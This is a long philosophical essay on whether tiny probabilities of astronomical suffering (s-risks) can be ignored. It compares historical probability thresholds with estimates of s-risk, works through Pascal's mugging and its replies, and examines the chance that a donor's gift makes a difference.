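To illustrate the Center's argument from many routes, suppose there are ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. This is about ten times Buffon's threshold, which a single route only just reaches.

Correlation between the ten routes can reduce the chance of an s-risk by at most a factor of ten. The chance is highest, at 1 in 1,000, if no two routes can happen together, and lowest, at 1 in 10,000, if either all ten happen or none does.

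A condition that all the routes share may not have much effect either. Suppose all ten require civilisation to spread beyond Earth, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 already takes this into account. If the chance of spreading is 10%, each route has a 1 in 1,000 chance once civilisation spreads, and the total is still about 1 in 1,000. If the chance of spreading is only 1 in 5,000, each route must have a 50% chance once civilisation spreads. Several of them would then usually happen together, and the total falls to about 1 in 5,000.

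Estimating each route on the assumption that civilisation spreads, and then forgetting that assumption, is a worse mistake. If the chance of spreading is 1%, ten routes that would each have a 1 in 10,000 chance afterwards add up to 1 in 100,000 overall, not 1 in 1,000. The Center's examples partly avoid this problem because they don't all depend on the same conditions. A proof that digital minds are impossible would rule out the scenarios in which such minds suffer, but not those involving animal farming or a dictatorship that can never be overthrown.

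But we learn little from the number of routes until someone has estimated the probability of at least one. We could divide the spread of animal farming to other planets into ten routes, one for each species, and the total probability would stay the same. And if each route had a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, even a hundred of them would add up to at most 10⁻¹⁶, which is still below Monton's threshold. The argument works best against someone who has dismissed each scenario because its probability was slightly below a threshold.

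#### Familiar mechanisms

Most of the mechanisms behind s-risks have already caused suffering on a smaller scale, and the Center takes this as evidence that they could do so again. Sotala similarly argues in the Future of Life Institute interview that technology has not consistently reduced suffering. Better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and better farming methods allowed people to keep huge numbers of animals in terrible conditions.

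Sotala's two cases are good evidence against extremely low probabilities for incidental s-risks. In both, a new technology made it profitable to use other beings, and the people who profited gave those beings little moral weight. It would be odd to put the chance of this happening again with a more powerful technology below one in a million. But an s-risk also requires the practice to continue while civilisation grows to an astronomical size, which has never happened. People also abolished the slave trade, and cultivated meat might end factory farming.

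The precedents are weaker for the worst outcomes. People who profit from suffering have no reason to cause more of it than the work requires, and will stop if a cheaper method appears. DiGiovanni notes that if digital workers that hardly suffer turn out to be very easy to design, an s-risk from their labour is unlikely by default. People who want others to suffer for its own sake have no such limit, but they are rare. They may still have disproportionate influence, because sadism tends to go together with manipulativeness and other traits that help people gain power. A dictator also would not need to be a sadist to inflict extreme suffering, since many people want to punish wrongdoers more than deterrence requires.

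#### Technology

Technology increases the amount of suffering that people or machines could cause. The Center points out that nobody a few centuries ago could have imagined a city burning in seconds, and that future inventions may make astronomical suffering possible in ways we can't imagine either. This is a reason to think the list of known scenarios may be incomplete. But we can't infer from it how much probability to add for the unknown ones, and the same inventions could produce unexpected ways of preventing suffering.

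Greater power leads to more suffering only if somebody has a reason to use it in a way that causes suffering. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that s-risks stay unlikely because agents generally pursue happiness and avoid suffering. But it adds that a flourishing future may need many things at once, such as justice and beauty as well as happiness, whereas extreme suffering is bad on almost any view and may be simpler to bring about. Nobody knows how strong either tendency would be in a technologically advanced civilisation. Technology may make s-risks possible, but most of the disagreement about their probability is over what people or AI systems would then want.

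#### Population

The probability of an s-risk in the broad sense depends heavily on population. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and another that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. To avoid a broad s-risk, a civilisation of that size would have to eliminate severe suffering almost completely, which no human society has managed. So a broad s-risk looks fairly likely if civilisation expands that far, and the main uncertainty is whether it will.

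A larger population has much less effect on the probability of an outcome worse than extinction. Suppose one life in a thousand is terrible and the rest are happy. Making the population a trillion times larger produces a trillion times as many terrible lives, but the proportion stays the same, so someone who thought the smaller world better than extinction would normally think the same of the larger one. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would count both worlds as worse than extinction. So a larger population does not help raise the probability of the worst futures above the threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

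### An estimate from a survey

We can also estimate the probability of astronomical suffering from forecasts of human extinction and loss of control. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. They didn't say what share of those futures would contain astronomical suffering, but we can calculate how large that share would have to be for the risk to exceed a given threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities.

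If *f* is the fraction of those futures that are s-risks, the probability of an s-risk by this path is 0.25 × *f*. This probability equals 1 in 1,000 if *f* is 1 in 250, and Buffon's 1 in 10,000 if *f* is 1 in 2,500. It is below 1 in a million only if fewer than 1 in 250,000 of the futures are s-risks, and below Monton's threshold only if fewer than 1 in 500 trillion are.

Someone who accepts the 25% and still wants to dismiss s-risks with a threshold of one in a million must therefore be extremely confident about what happens after humans lose control. One way to get a very small fraction is to multiply the probabilities of the conditions that an s-risk requires. An AI has to spread widely, create minds, make some of them capable of suffering, and have a reason to let them suffer. If each of these four conditions has a one in ten chance given the ones before it, then *f* is 1 in 10,000 and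 the probability of an s-risk is 1 in 40,000. That is below Buffon's threshold but well above one in a million. With six such conditions, the probability would be 1 in 4 million.

A long list of conditions can make s-risks seem less likely than they are, however. An AI that has spread across many star systems has more uses for artificial minds than one that has stayed on Earth, so if the first condition holds, the second may be much more likely than one in ten. Some s-risks also don't require every condition on the list. For example, an AI could cause one by spreading wild animals to other planets, without creating artificial minds.

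The 25% can be challenged, since the people at the meeting mostly work on these dangers because they already consider them serious. At 5%, the lowest answer anyone gave, the probability of s-risks would stay below one in a million only if fewer than 1 in 50,000 of the futures were s-risks. Aird's database includes a median estimate of 1% for human extinction by 2100, from users of the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. With that estimate, the fraction would have to be below 1 in 10,000.

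Some forecasters give much lower probabilities. In a tournament where specialists and experienced forecasters estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, estimates ranged from just under one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. For a forecaster at the low end, the probability of an s-risk following extinction by AI is below one in a million, even if every such extinction leads to one. That forecaster could still think AI is much more likely to take control without killing everyone, so the estimate doesn't determine their total probability of s-risks.

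The survey also combines futures that have little in common. A pandemic that killed everyone and left no machines running would end human suffering and prevent people from spreading it to other planets. If AI caused the extinction, however, it might carry on developing technology, as 80,000 Hours notes. Disempowerment need not be bad, and one respondent distinguished it from a future in which people deliberately hand over control to successors who share many of their values. Even if eight billion people lived miserably under an AI's control, their suffering would not be astronomical unless it continued for an extremely long time or spread to many more beings.

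The calculation leaves out every s-risk in which humans stay in charge. A prosperous civilisation could take factory farming into space, or create digital workers without checking whether they suffer. A human dictator with advanced AI could cause worse suffering, and it isn't clear whether the respondents would have counted such a dictatorship as the disempowerment of humanity. The calculation also leaves out natural s-risks and any that begin after 2100. These omissions matter most for s-risks in the broad sense, which may be most likely in a large and mostly happy civilisation.

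### The estimates beside the thresholds

The table below compares only the numerical values of the estimates and thresholds, although some of the thresholds originally applied to periods of days or years. An estimate "counts" if it is above the threshold and is "ignored" if it is below.

A probability of 1 in 1,000 is above all five thresholds in the table, and only Jacob Bernoulli's standard of 999/1000 would exclude it. Kokotajlo's central estimate of 1 in 30,000 is below Buffon's threshold and above the other four. At the low end of his range, Daniel Bernoulli's and Condorcet's thresholds exclude it too, so his uncertainty alone can change whether the risk is ignored under three of the five thresholds. Fodor's figure for an AI catastrophe, divided by a thousand, gives 1 in 2 million, low enough for a regulator to ignore. Monton's threshold excludes only the calculation that assumes a random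 goal.

| Estimate | Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Daniel Bernoulli, 1 in 100,000 | Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Regulators, 1 in 1,000,000 | Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 1 in 1,000 | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Kokotajlo, high end, 1 in 3,000 | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Kokotajlo, central, 1 in 30,000 | ignored | counts | counts | counts | counts |
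| Kokotajlo, low end, 1 in 300,000 | ignored | ignored | ignored | counts | counts |
| A thousandth of Fodor's figure, 1 in 2,000,000 | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | counts |
| AI with a random goal, below 10⁻⁶⁰ | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |

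## How small the probabilities in Pascal's mugging are

The probabilities in the original Pascal's mugging cases are far below almost every estimate for astronomical suffering. In those cases, someone makes up an enormous number so that a ridiculous claim looks worth acting on. Calling an s-risk a Pascal's mugging suggests that the same thing has happened, and it is an easier way to dismiss the risk than defending a probability threshold.

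### Three muggings

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the name, imagines a stranger who claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. The stranger threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. One arrow means raising to a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat that step, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high, each three the exponent of the one below. A tower of only four threes already has more than three trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The number in the threat, 3↑↑↑↑3, is far larger than even the three-arrow tower.

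Yudkowsky doesn't say how likely the stranger's story is, because the exact probability hardly matters. Even if it were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give more or less 3↑↑↑↑3. Most people would laugh and keep their five dollars. Yudkowsky worried about an AI built to follow the arithmetic, because it would lack that instinct.

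The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with specific probabilities. A mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley, realises he has forgotten his gun, and instead offers to pay Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will pay. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres, which would be a bargain at those odds, but Pascal answers that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100.

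The mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the probability that he has them at one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability that he has them and will also keep any promise he makes that night, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises him 10¹⁸ extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth about one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number and can find no flaw in the calculation, so he hands over his wallet.

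Under Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, Pascal would have kept his wallet, but only narrowly, because his final probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is just five times smaller than the threshold. If he had given the mugger's whole story a probability of 1 in a quadrillion, he would have had to give the offer full weight under Monton's rule.

Monton gives his own, nastier version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. A stranger hands you a child and asks you to torture it, saying that this will spare a great many creatures in a distant galaxy from terrible and unjust suffering. If the stranger names enough creatures, and your credence doesn't fall as the number rises, maximizing expected value requires you to torture the child. This case is the closest of the three to an s-risk, because the promised benefit is preventing suffering on a huge scale. It is also harder to dismiss,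 since someone might pay five dollars to be on the safe side, but hardly anyone would torture a child for that reason.

### How the mugger wins

Pascal loses his wallet because he states one probability for every promise the mugger might make. A minute earlier, he had rightly refused to give a promise of 20,000 livres the same credence as a promise of 100. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, compare the trick to a game of naming the higher number, which the second player can always win. If Pascal had said 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have offered 10³² happy days, for the same expected gain of 100 happy days. Making the bigger promise takes the mugger no extra effort, and any passer-by could make it too.

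The only evidence for the promise is the mugger's word. Bostrom's mugger insists that his word must count as at least slight evidence, but Hiller and Hasan think it may count against him. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little reason to want ten livres. If such a being is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary crook to ask for a wallet, then by Bayes' rule the request should make Pascal a thousand times less confident that he has met one.

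Hiller and Hasan's main reply is that the opposite story is about as likely. Another visitor from the Seventh Dimension, where the mugger says he comes from, might reward Pascal for refusing the mugger. Pascal didn't think of that possibility because nobody mentioned it. Critics of Pascal's original wager on God similarly argue that a god might reward only atheists.

But the two possibilities have to cancel almost perfectly. In Bostrom's case, with 10¹⁸ days at stake, a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ between the two probabilities is worth one day, which is the value of the wallet. Since the probabilities are around 10⁻¹⁶, they must match to within about 1%. Yudkowsky points out that with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, any difference at all would dominate the decision. One commenter on his post thought there would be a difference, because people keep their word more often than they would by chance.

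Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to favour either possibility, so his credences should be equal even if the objective chances are not. I think this is persuasive in cases like the mugging, where we have no evidence either way. It is much less persuasive when we have some idea whether an act makes an outcome more or less likely, and Hiller and Hasan agree. They note that driving a car could conceivably make the climate better but is more likely to make it worse, so the small risks from driving don't cancel out.

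### Lowering credence as the promise grows

Another reply is that Pascal's credence in the promise should fall at least as fast as the number of happy days promised rises. If he gives a promise of N happy days a probability of at most c/N, for some small constant c, its expected value is at most N × c/N = c, however large N is. If the probability falls more slowly, say as 1/√N, the expected value is √N, which the mugger can make as large as he likes by promising more days.

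The simplicity prior from the last section, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of description, is too slow in this way. It can handle a fairly large promise. According to *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013), a proper description of the mugger's universe, powers and motives might take more than 332 bits, which would put the probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, low enough to cancel an offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But "3↑↑↑↑3" describes a vastly larger number in a few symbols, so the promise can grow enormously while the description hardly gets longer.

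For the same reason, Yudkowsky thinks the stakes in Bostrom's dialogue are too small to show the real problem. He would readily assign a probability below one in 10¹⁸ to a random person having the powers the mugger claims, which makes the offer a bad one. He thinks the kind of problem he had in mind requires at least a double exponential, something like 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, and doesn't arise for quantities that fit inside the visible universe.

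The probability might fall more steeply because, as the economist Robin Hanson suggested, very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of N others. If only about one person in N can have that much influence, then my prior probability of being that person should be about 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Someone who accepts it judges the mugger's offer by the strength of his evidence, because the penalty cancels out the number of lives he names.

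The penalty can also be so severe that it makes some truths impossible to learn. In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger offers to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives for five dollars, and his listener gives this a prior probability of one over that number. Even after the stranger tears open a fiery hole in the sky, the listener refuses, because he would need something like 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence and his eyes take in about a million bits a second. Days later, he has to reject a simple and very well confirmed theory of physics because it implies that humanity could have that many descendants.

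Hiller and Hasan raise a different problem. Their Pascal thinks that if the mugger promises x happy days, the chance of receiving them is 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). Multiplied by x, this is always less than a millionth of a day, so no single promise is worth the wallet. The mugger's boss then says that whenever the mugger would have promised x days, she will have 2ˣ colleagues each promise x days as well. Pascal had put the chance of a promise of x days at 1/2ˣ, which cancels the 2ˣ, so the expected number of days from the colleagues is the sum of x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) over every x. The terms rise towards a millionth as x grows, so the sum is infinite. It is still infinite if Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to reflect how far-fetched the boss's story is. He can avoid this result by choosing a steeper function, but his only reason for choosing it is that he wants to keep his wallet.

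The usual complaint about such priors is that they are motivated reasoning. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of this complaint and replies that all learning starts from a similar assumption. If we begin by treating every sequence of 100 coin tosses as equally likely, then even after 99 heads the next toss is still fifty-fifty. We expect heads only because we assumed from the start that simple patterns are more likely. A reader objected that many odd assumptions would also let us learn, so usefulness alone can't show which one is right. I don't think the essay has a good answer to that.

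The paper's description of what the prior does in practice is more helpful. Someone with such a prior can reject an argument of the form "we can't rule this out, and it would be terrible" but remain open to one that gives a good reason to believe in a particular small chance, as when a voter works out the odds of a tied election. In the literature on s-risks, the Center for Reducing Suffering's appeal to inventions nobody can yet imagine is close to the first kind of argument. The argument that a profitable practice like factory farming could spread with the civilisation that profits from it is of the second kind.

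### S-risks beside the mugger

An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance is a trillion times as likely as one with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. The first is about as likely as a fair coin landing tails ten times in a row, and the second about as likely as it landing tails fifty times in a row.

| Claim | Probability | Tails in a row |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mugger repays tenfold, in Bostrom's dialogue | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
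| Kokotajlo's central estimate for an AI with reversed values | 1 in 30,000 | 15 |
| A thousandth of Fodor's figure for an AI catastrophe | 1 in 2 million | 21 |
| The mugger has magical powers | 1 in a quadrillion | 50 |
| The mugger has them and will keep any promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 53 |
| An AI with a random goal wants to simulate people alive today | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 200 |

An s-risk with a probability of one in a thousand would be about as likely as the mugger keeping his first offer, which involved no magic. Even the 1 in 2 million figure is 500 million times Pascal's credence in the magic. These ratios deserve little weight, because they compare informal guesses with a number that Bostrom gave to a fictional character. Still, someone who thinks s-risks are as absurd as the Seventh Dimension would need to argue that the guesses are hundreds of millions of times too high.

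Yudkowsky came to regret the name because people began to use it for any proposal with high stakes, whatever the probability. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* also calls this a mistake, and compares work on existential risk to voting, which few people consider a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) objects to a narrower usage, which applies the name to any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes, such as one based on a low chance of stopping unsafe AI. High stakes don't make a probability low or high, so each scenario still has to pass the tests that the mugger fails.

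The stakes of an s-risk are limited. If a star can support 10²⁵ minds, a galaxy has around 10¹¹ stars, and humanity could settle tens of millions of galaxies, the limit is about 10⁴³ minds at a time. A person arguing for work on s-risks therefore can't answer every doubt by raising the number of victims, as the mugger can. But even within this limit, a 10⁻²⁶ chance of 10⁴³ victims comes to 10¹⁷ victims in expectation, over ten million times the number of people alive. Anyone who cares about an s-risk only because of such a calculation is reasoning as Pascal did with the mugger.

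Someone can also name the stakes of an s-risk after the probability is given. Kokotajlo gave his 1 in 30,000 without saying how much suffering he had in mind. Multiplying it by 10⁴³ victims would repeat the mugger's trick, because a person who assigns 1 in 30,000 to a catastrophe of unstated size may assign a far lower probability to one that fills tens of millions of galaxies. The honest procedure is to fix the size first and then estimate the probability.

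The larger catastrophe should get a somewhat lower probability, since expansion might fail at each stage, but the probability need not fall in proportion to the number of victims. A civilisation that has filled one star system with suffering workers can send the same machinery to ten more. Hanson's penalty doesn't change this, because it applies to the claim that one person controls the fate of all those victims, and an s-risk can happen without anyone having that control. Penalising a hypothesis for size alone would be even stranger. Yudkowsky asks whether we should then believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a small universe takes less computation than a large one.

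We also don't have to take anyone's word for the mechanism. People who campaign about s-risks may want donations, as the mugger wants a wallet, but a sceptic can check the history of factory farming without trusting them. Explicit threats are the exception. If an AI or a government threatened to torture 10²⁵ simulated minds unless it got its way, the listener would be in much the same position as Pascal, unless there was separate evidence that it had the computers to do it. Giving in whenever the number is large enough would also invite more threats.

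Some efforts to reduce s-risks, however, may be just as likely to increase them. Laws against cruelty to digital minds would presumably reduce their suffering more often than they increased it, so that case resembles Hiller and Hasan's car. But work on giving AI human values could either prevent a catastrophe or make Kokotajlo's reversed AI possible. Someone who can't tell which effect is larger has some reason to treat them as cancelling, even if both are quite likely.

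### The prior of 10⁻⁶⁰

The bottom row of the table is the best numerical case for calling an s-risk Pascalian. Its probability comes from the simplicity prior and assumes that the scenario takes 200 bits to specify. The forum author who made the calculation thought 200 bits was probably an underestimate, since simulating a conscious mind is complicated. At 300 bits, the prior would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Either figure is far lower than the probability assigned to Bostrom's mugger keeping his promise.

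But many true things have a simplicity prior that low. Battery farms exist, though describing one from scratch, with no prior knowledge of animals, buildings or money, would take far more than 200 bits. A prior is the probability assigned before seeing any evidence, and evidence can raise that probability quickly. Yudkowsky gives the example of tossing a coin twenty times and writing down the results. That exact sequence had a prior probability of about one in a million, but the person who recorded it now believes it happened.

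A scenario built from familiar parts can start with a much higher probability, because we already know about the parts. Suppose that describing the world as we know it takes k bits, and describing the same world with the scenario added takes K. Given what we know, the scenario's probability is then roughly 1 in 2^(K − k). If a scenario takes 200 bits from scratch, but 180 of them describe animals, computers and people who profit from cheap labour, the remaining 20 bits give it a probability of about one in a million. With 10 bits left over, the probability would be about one in a thousand. With 100, it would be below 10⁻³⁰, and every threshold from Buffon's to Monton's would still exclude the scenario.

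Nobody has counted the extra bits for a real s-risk, so this method doesn't give us an estimate of its probability. The forum author also reasonably worried that speculative arguments can raise a very low prior only slightly. That seems right for an AI whose goals could be anything, because we have little beyond speculation to go on. But it doesn't apply to the spread of animal farming to other planets, because the animals, the farms and the motive already exist. We just don't know whether people will settle other planets and still want to farm animals when they do.

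### A mugging without magic

The hardest case for anyone defending work on s-risks is in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), where a stranger in a pub suggests that a descendant of Pascal should buy him a pint. This mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on a Seventh Dimension. The stakes are finite and the listener can check the facts. As Hiller and Hasan summarise it, expected utility theory then requires us to make every decision, however small, for the long-term good of humanity. Balfour's mugger suggests that this may be a reason to abandon the theory.

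Hiller and Hasan don't accept the conclusion, partly because they think at least some of these remote effects cancel. Where the effects don't cancel, Balfour's case is a problem for work on s-risks. A person can give an s-risk a probability of one in a thousand, on good evidence and with the stakes fixed in advance, unlike in the mugger's story. But their chance of preventing it can still be only one in a quadrillion, the same probability Pascal gave to the mugger's magic.

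## The probability of the outcome and the probability of making a difference

The difference-making probability of an act that lowers a risk is the chance that the act changes the outcome, and it can't be larger than the risk itself. Nobody can reduce a one-in-a-thousand risk by more than one in a thousand, and most people can reduce it by far less. So a rule that applies the threshold to the difference-making probability dismisses every risk that it would dismiss if it applied the same threshold to the probability of the outcome, and many more.

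### A $10,000 gift

Suppose an s-risk has a probability of one in a thousand, and spending a billion dollars well would cut that probability by a tenth, from 10⁻³ to 9 × 10⁻⁴. A donor who gives $10,000 supplies one hundred-thousandth of the money. If the reduction is proportional to the amount given, the gift lowers the probability by 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. That is a thousand times smaller than the regulators' one in a million and two million times larger than Monton's 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

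The idea of crediting a donor with a proportional share comes from the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), who call it naive but approximately correct. Their paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argues that effects on the far future matter most in today's biggest decisions. Organisations that work on large risks accept gifts of any size and do more when they have more money. The best projects tend to get funded first, so an early gift probably does more than its share and a late one less. But each dollar of a $10,000 gift would have to do a thousand times as much as the average dollar for the gift to have a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference.

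The arithmetic changes if the billion dollars pays for a single project that achieves nothing until it is fully funded. Then the gift matters only if everyone else leaves the project short by $10,000 or less. A donor who thinks the others are equally likely to raise any amount up to $2 billion has a 1 in 200,000 chance of completing the funding. The finished project lowers the risk by 10⁻⁴, so the gift lowers it by 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the proportional share.

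The total hardly changes, but what the donor knows about other people now matters a lot. If she learns that the project is exactly $10,000 short, her gift alone lowers the risk by 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the regulators' threshold. If fundraising is going so badly that her chance of closing the gap is one in a billion, the gift lowers the risk by 10⁻¹³. Monton would still count the gift, because his threshold would exclude it only if that chance fell below 5 × 10⁻¹².

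She also has to multiply the probabilities of the steps before comparing the result with her one-in-a-million threshold. The project has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being completed and, if completed, a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the s-risk. Each probability is above the threshold, but their product, 1 in 2 billion, is below it. If she tested each step separately, almost any tiny probability would pass once someone had divided it into enough steps.

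Tarsney (2023) suggests in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of causing one. Posting the cheque a minute later could do either. The chance that a gift makes a difference would then not be small, and a threshold applied to it would exclude nothing. The 10⁻⁹ therefore has to be the net reduction in risk, after subtracting the chance that the gift backfires.

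### Which probability each author meant

When they proposed thresholds, Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli, Borel and Monton all started from the probability of an outcome, such as a death or a long run of tails, rather than a donor's chance of averting a catastrophe. Most of them were also interested in gambling, where the two kinds of probability are usually the same, because a lottery ticket's chance of winning is also the chance that buying it makes a difference.

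Condorcet did use a difference between two probabilities, the chances of dying at 47 and at 37, but no act produces that difference. Regulators come closer to measuring the difference an act makes. In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Adler (2007) distinguishes simple from incremental probabilities. If Jim has a 0.01 chance of cancer without exposure to a chemical and a 0.0101 chance with it, the incremental probability is 0.0001. American agencies mostly use incremental probabilities. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency considers tighter emission standards if a pollutant adds more than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person. The workplace regulator is less strict and does not regulate a carcinogen if a worker's added lifetime risk is well below one in a thousand.

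That increment is the risk a chemical adds for one person. The agency's chance of making a difference can be much larger. If 300 million people each face a separate extra risk of one in a million, a ban would save about 300 lives, and it would almost certainly save at least one. An agency that doesn't ban such a chemical is passing up a near-certain chance to save lives, so a donor who ignores a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an s-risk can't cite the agency's practice as a precedent.

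The table shows what each author had in mind and how much spending would lower the s-risk by the threshold amount, assuming the proportional rate in the example.

| Threshold | Probability the author had in mind | Spending needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | a 56-year-old man dies today | $1 billion |
| Daniel Bernoulli, 1 in 100,000 | a healthy man of that age dies today | $100 million |
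| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | extra chance of dying today at 47 rather than 37 | $69 million |
| Borel's human scale, 1 in 1,000,000 | a Parisian dies in traffic today | $10 million |
| Regulators, 1 in 1,000,000 | extra chance of harm to one exposed person | $10 million |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | about fifty tails in a row | half a cent |

Even a one-cent gift has a high enough probability of making a difference to exceed Monton's threshold, so the donor couldn't ignore it, but hardly anyone could give enough to exceed Buffon's threshold.

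### The argument for ignoring the risk

Kosonen sets out the case against giving using Shivani, Greaves and MacAskill's fictional donor. If Shivani spends $10,000 on bed nets against malaria, she saves about 2.5 lives. If she spends it on AI safety instead, she lowers the probability of human extinction, or something as bad, this century by an estimated 1 in 10 billion. The estimate is 1 in 50 trillion for spending on pandemics and 1 in 33,000 trillion for asteroids. A threshold of one in a million excludes all three, and even Monton's lower threshold excludes the asteroid estimate.

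To apply the argument to the s-risk, we divide the possibilities into three. The s-risk happens whether or not Shivani gives to prevent it (probability just below 0.001), happens only if she doesn't give (10⁻⁹), or doesn't happen either way (0.999). A rule that ignores possibilities below one in a million removes the second, the only one in which her gift makes a difference. She is then choosing between saving 2.5 lives and achieving nothing, so she buys the nets. She would do so even if she accepted that the s-risk has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would make 10²⁵ beings suffer. An expected-value maximiser would count the gift as sparing 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁵ = 10¹⁶ beings in expectation.

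Rules of this kind can also rank options in a circle, so that whichever one an agent picks, another is better. In Kosonen's example, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and Shivani ignores any chance of making a difference that is below 2%. A malaria charity would save two lives, an AI charity would lower the chance of catastrophe to 3%, and a mixed charity would lower it to 4% and save one life. The AI charity beats the malaria charity because a difference of two percentage points counts. The malaria charity beats the mixed charity because a one-point difference doesn't count and the malaria charity saves more lives. But the mixed charity beats the AI charity, because the chances of catastrophe again differ by only one point and only the mixed charity saves a life.

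Tarsney objects to focusing on the difference an act makes. He thinks we should care about how things turn out, whoever is responsible. In an election, the better candidate might already have a 50% chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Similarly, the s-risk has a probability of 0.001 without the gift and 0.000999999 with it, both far above one in a million. Rules that apply the threshold to outcomes, as naive and tail discounting do, may therefore still take the s-risk into account.

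This is a good argument against rules based only on difference-making, but it doesn't make the gift more appealing. Tarsney thinks anyone who dislikes giving up a sure gain for a tiny chance of a huge one will also dislike giving it up to raise a 50% chance of the huge gain by a tiny amount. Shivani still has to let two or three people die of malaria to change a probability in the ninth decimal place.

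### Seat belts

Greaves and MacAskill point out that people act on small probabilities every day without seeming fanatical. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it is sensible to reduce that risk with a helmet or a seat belt. They estimate that society can affect the far future with a higher probability than that. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at at least 0.1%, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then reduce the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

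They are less sure about individuals, because it is hard to find an everyday decision that depends on a chance of one in ten billion. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive. If the belt cuts the risk of a fatal accident by a third, it saves the driver's life about one time in a billion, which happens to match the probability for the $10,000 gift in the s-risk example. They add that people may wear seat belts on short trips for other reasons.

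*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay that defends discounting, makes two replies. One is that fastening a seat belt takes almost no effort, so it is more like picking up a lottery ticket from the ground than making a fanatic's sacrifice.

Relative to what is at stake, the sacrifice in the essay's example is closer to that of fastening a seat belt than the essay suggests. Its author supposes that $100 million could either save 100,000 people for certain or buy a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁴ future lives. Choosing the chance would sacrifice a billionth of the lives at stake, so for the two cases to be comparable, fastening a seat belt would have to be about a billionth as bad as dying. The author doubts that it is, but a billionth of fifty remaining years is about a second and a half, roughly the time it takes to fasten a belt. The choices feel different because letting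 100,000 people die is terrible in itself, however much is at stake on the other side.

The essay's other, stronger reply is to add up the risk and choose a policy for the total. Otherwise, a driver who ignores one-in-a-billion chances could leave the belt off for every mile of a 500-mile journey, while agreeing that a belt makes sense for the journey as a whole. The essay puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, so a lifelong habit of wearing a seat belt guards against a large risk. Kosonen attributes a similar view to Monton and Nicholas Smith, that someone who faces many relevantly similar choices should evaluate them together.

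The figure of 1 in 100 looks high. At the risk per mile that Greaves and MacAskill use, a driver would have to cover five million miles to reach it, and half a million miles would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. But a belt that removes a third of that smaller risk still has a 1 in 3,000 chance of saving the driver's life, which is above Buffon's threshold. So the reply works, and we can't use the one-mile drive to show that a single act with a one-in-a-billion chance of success is worth a real sacrifice.

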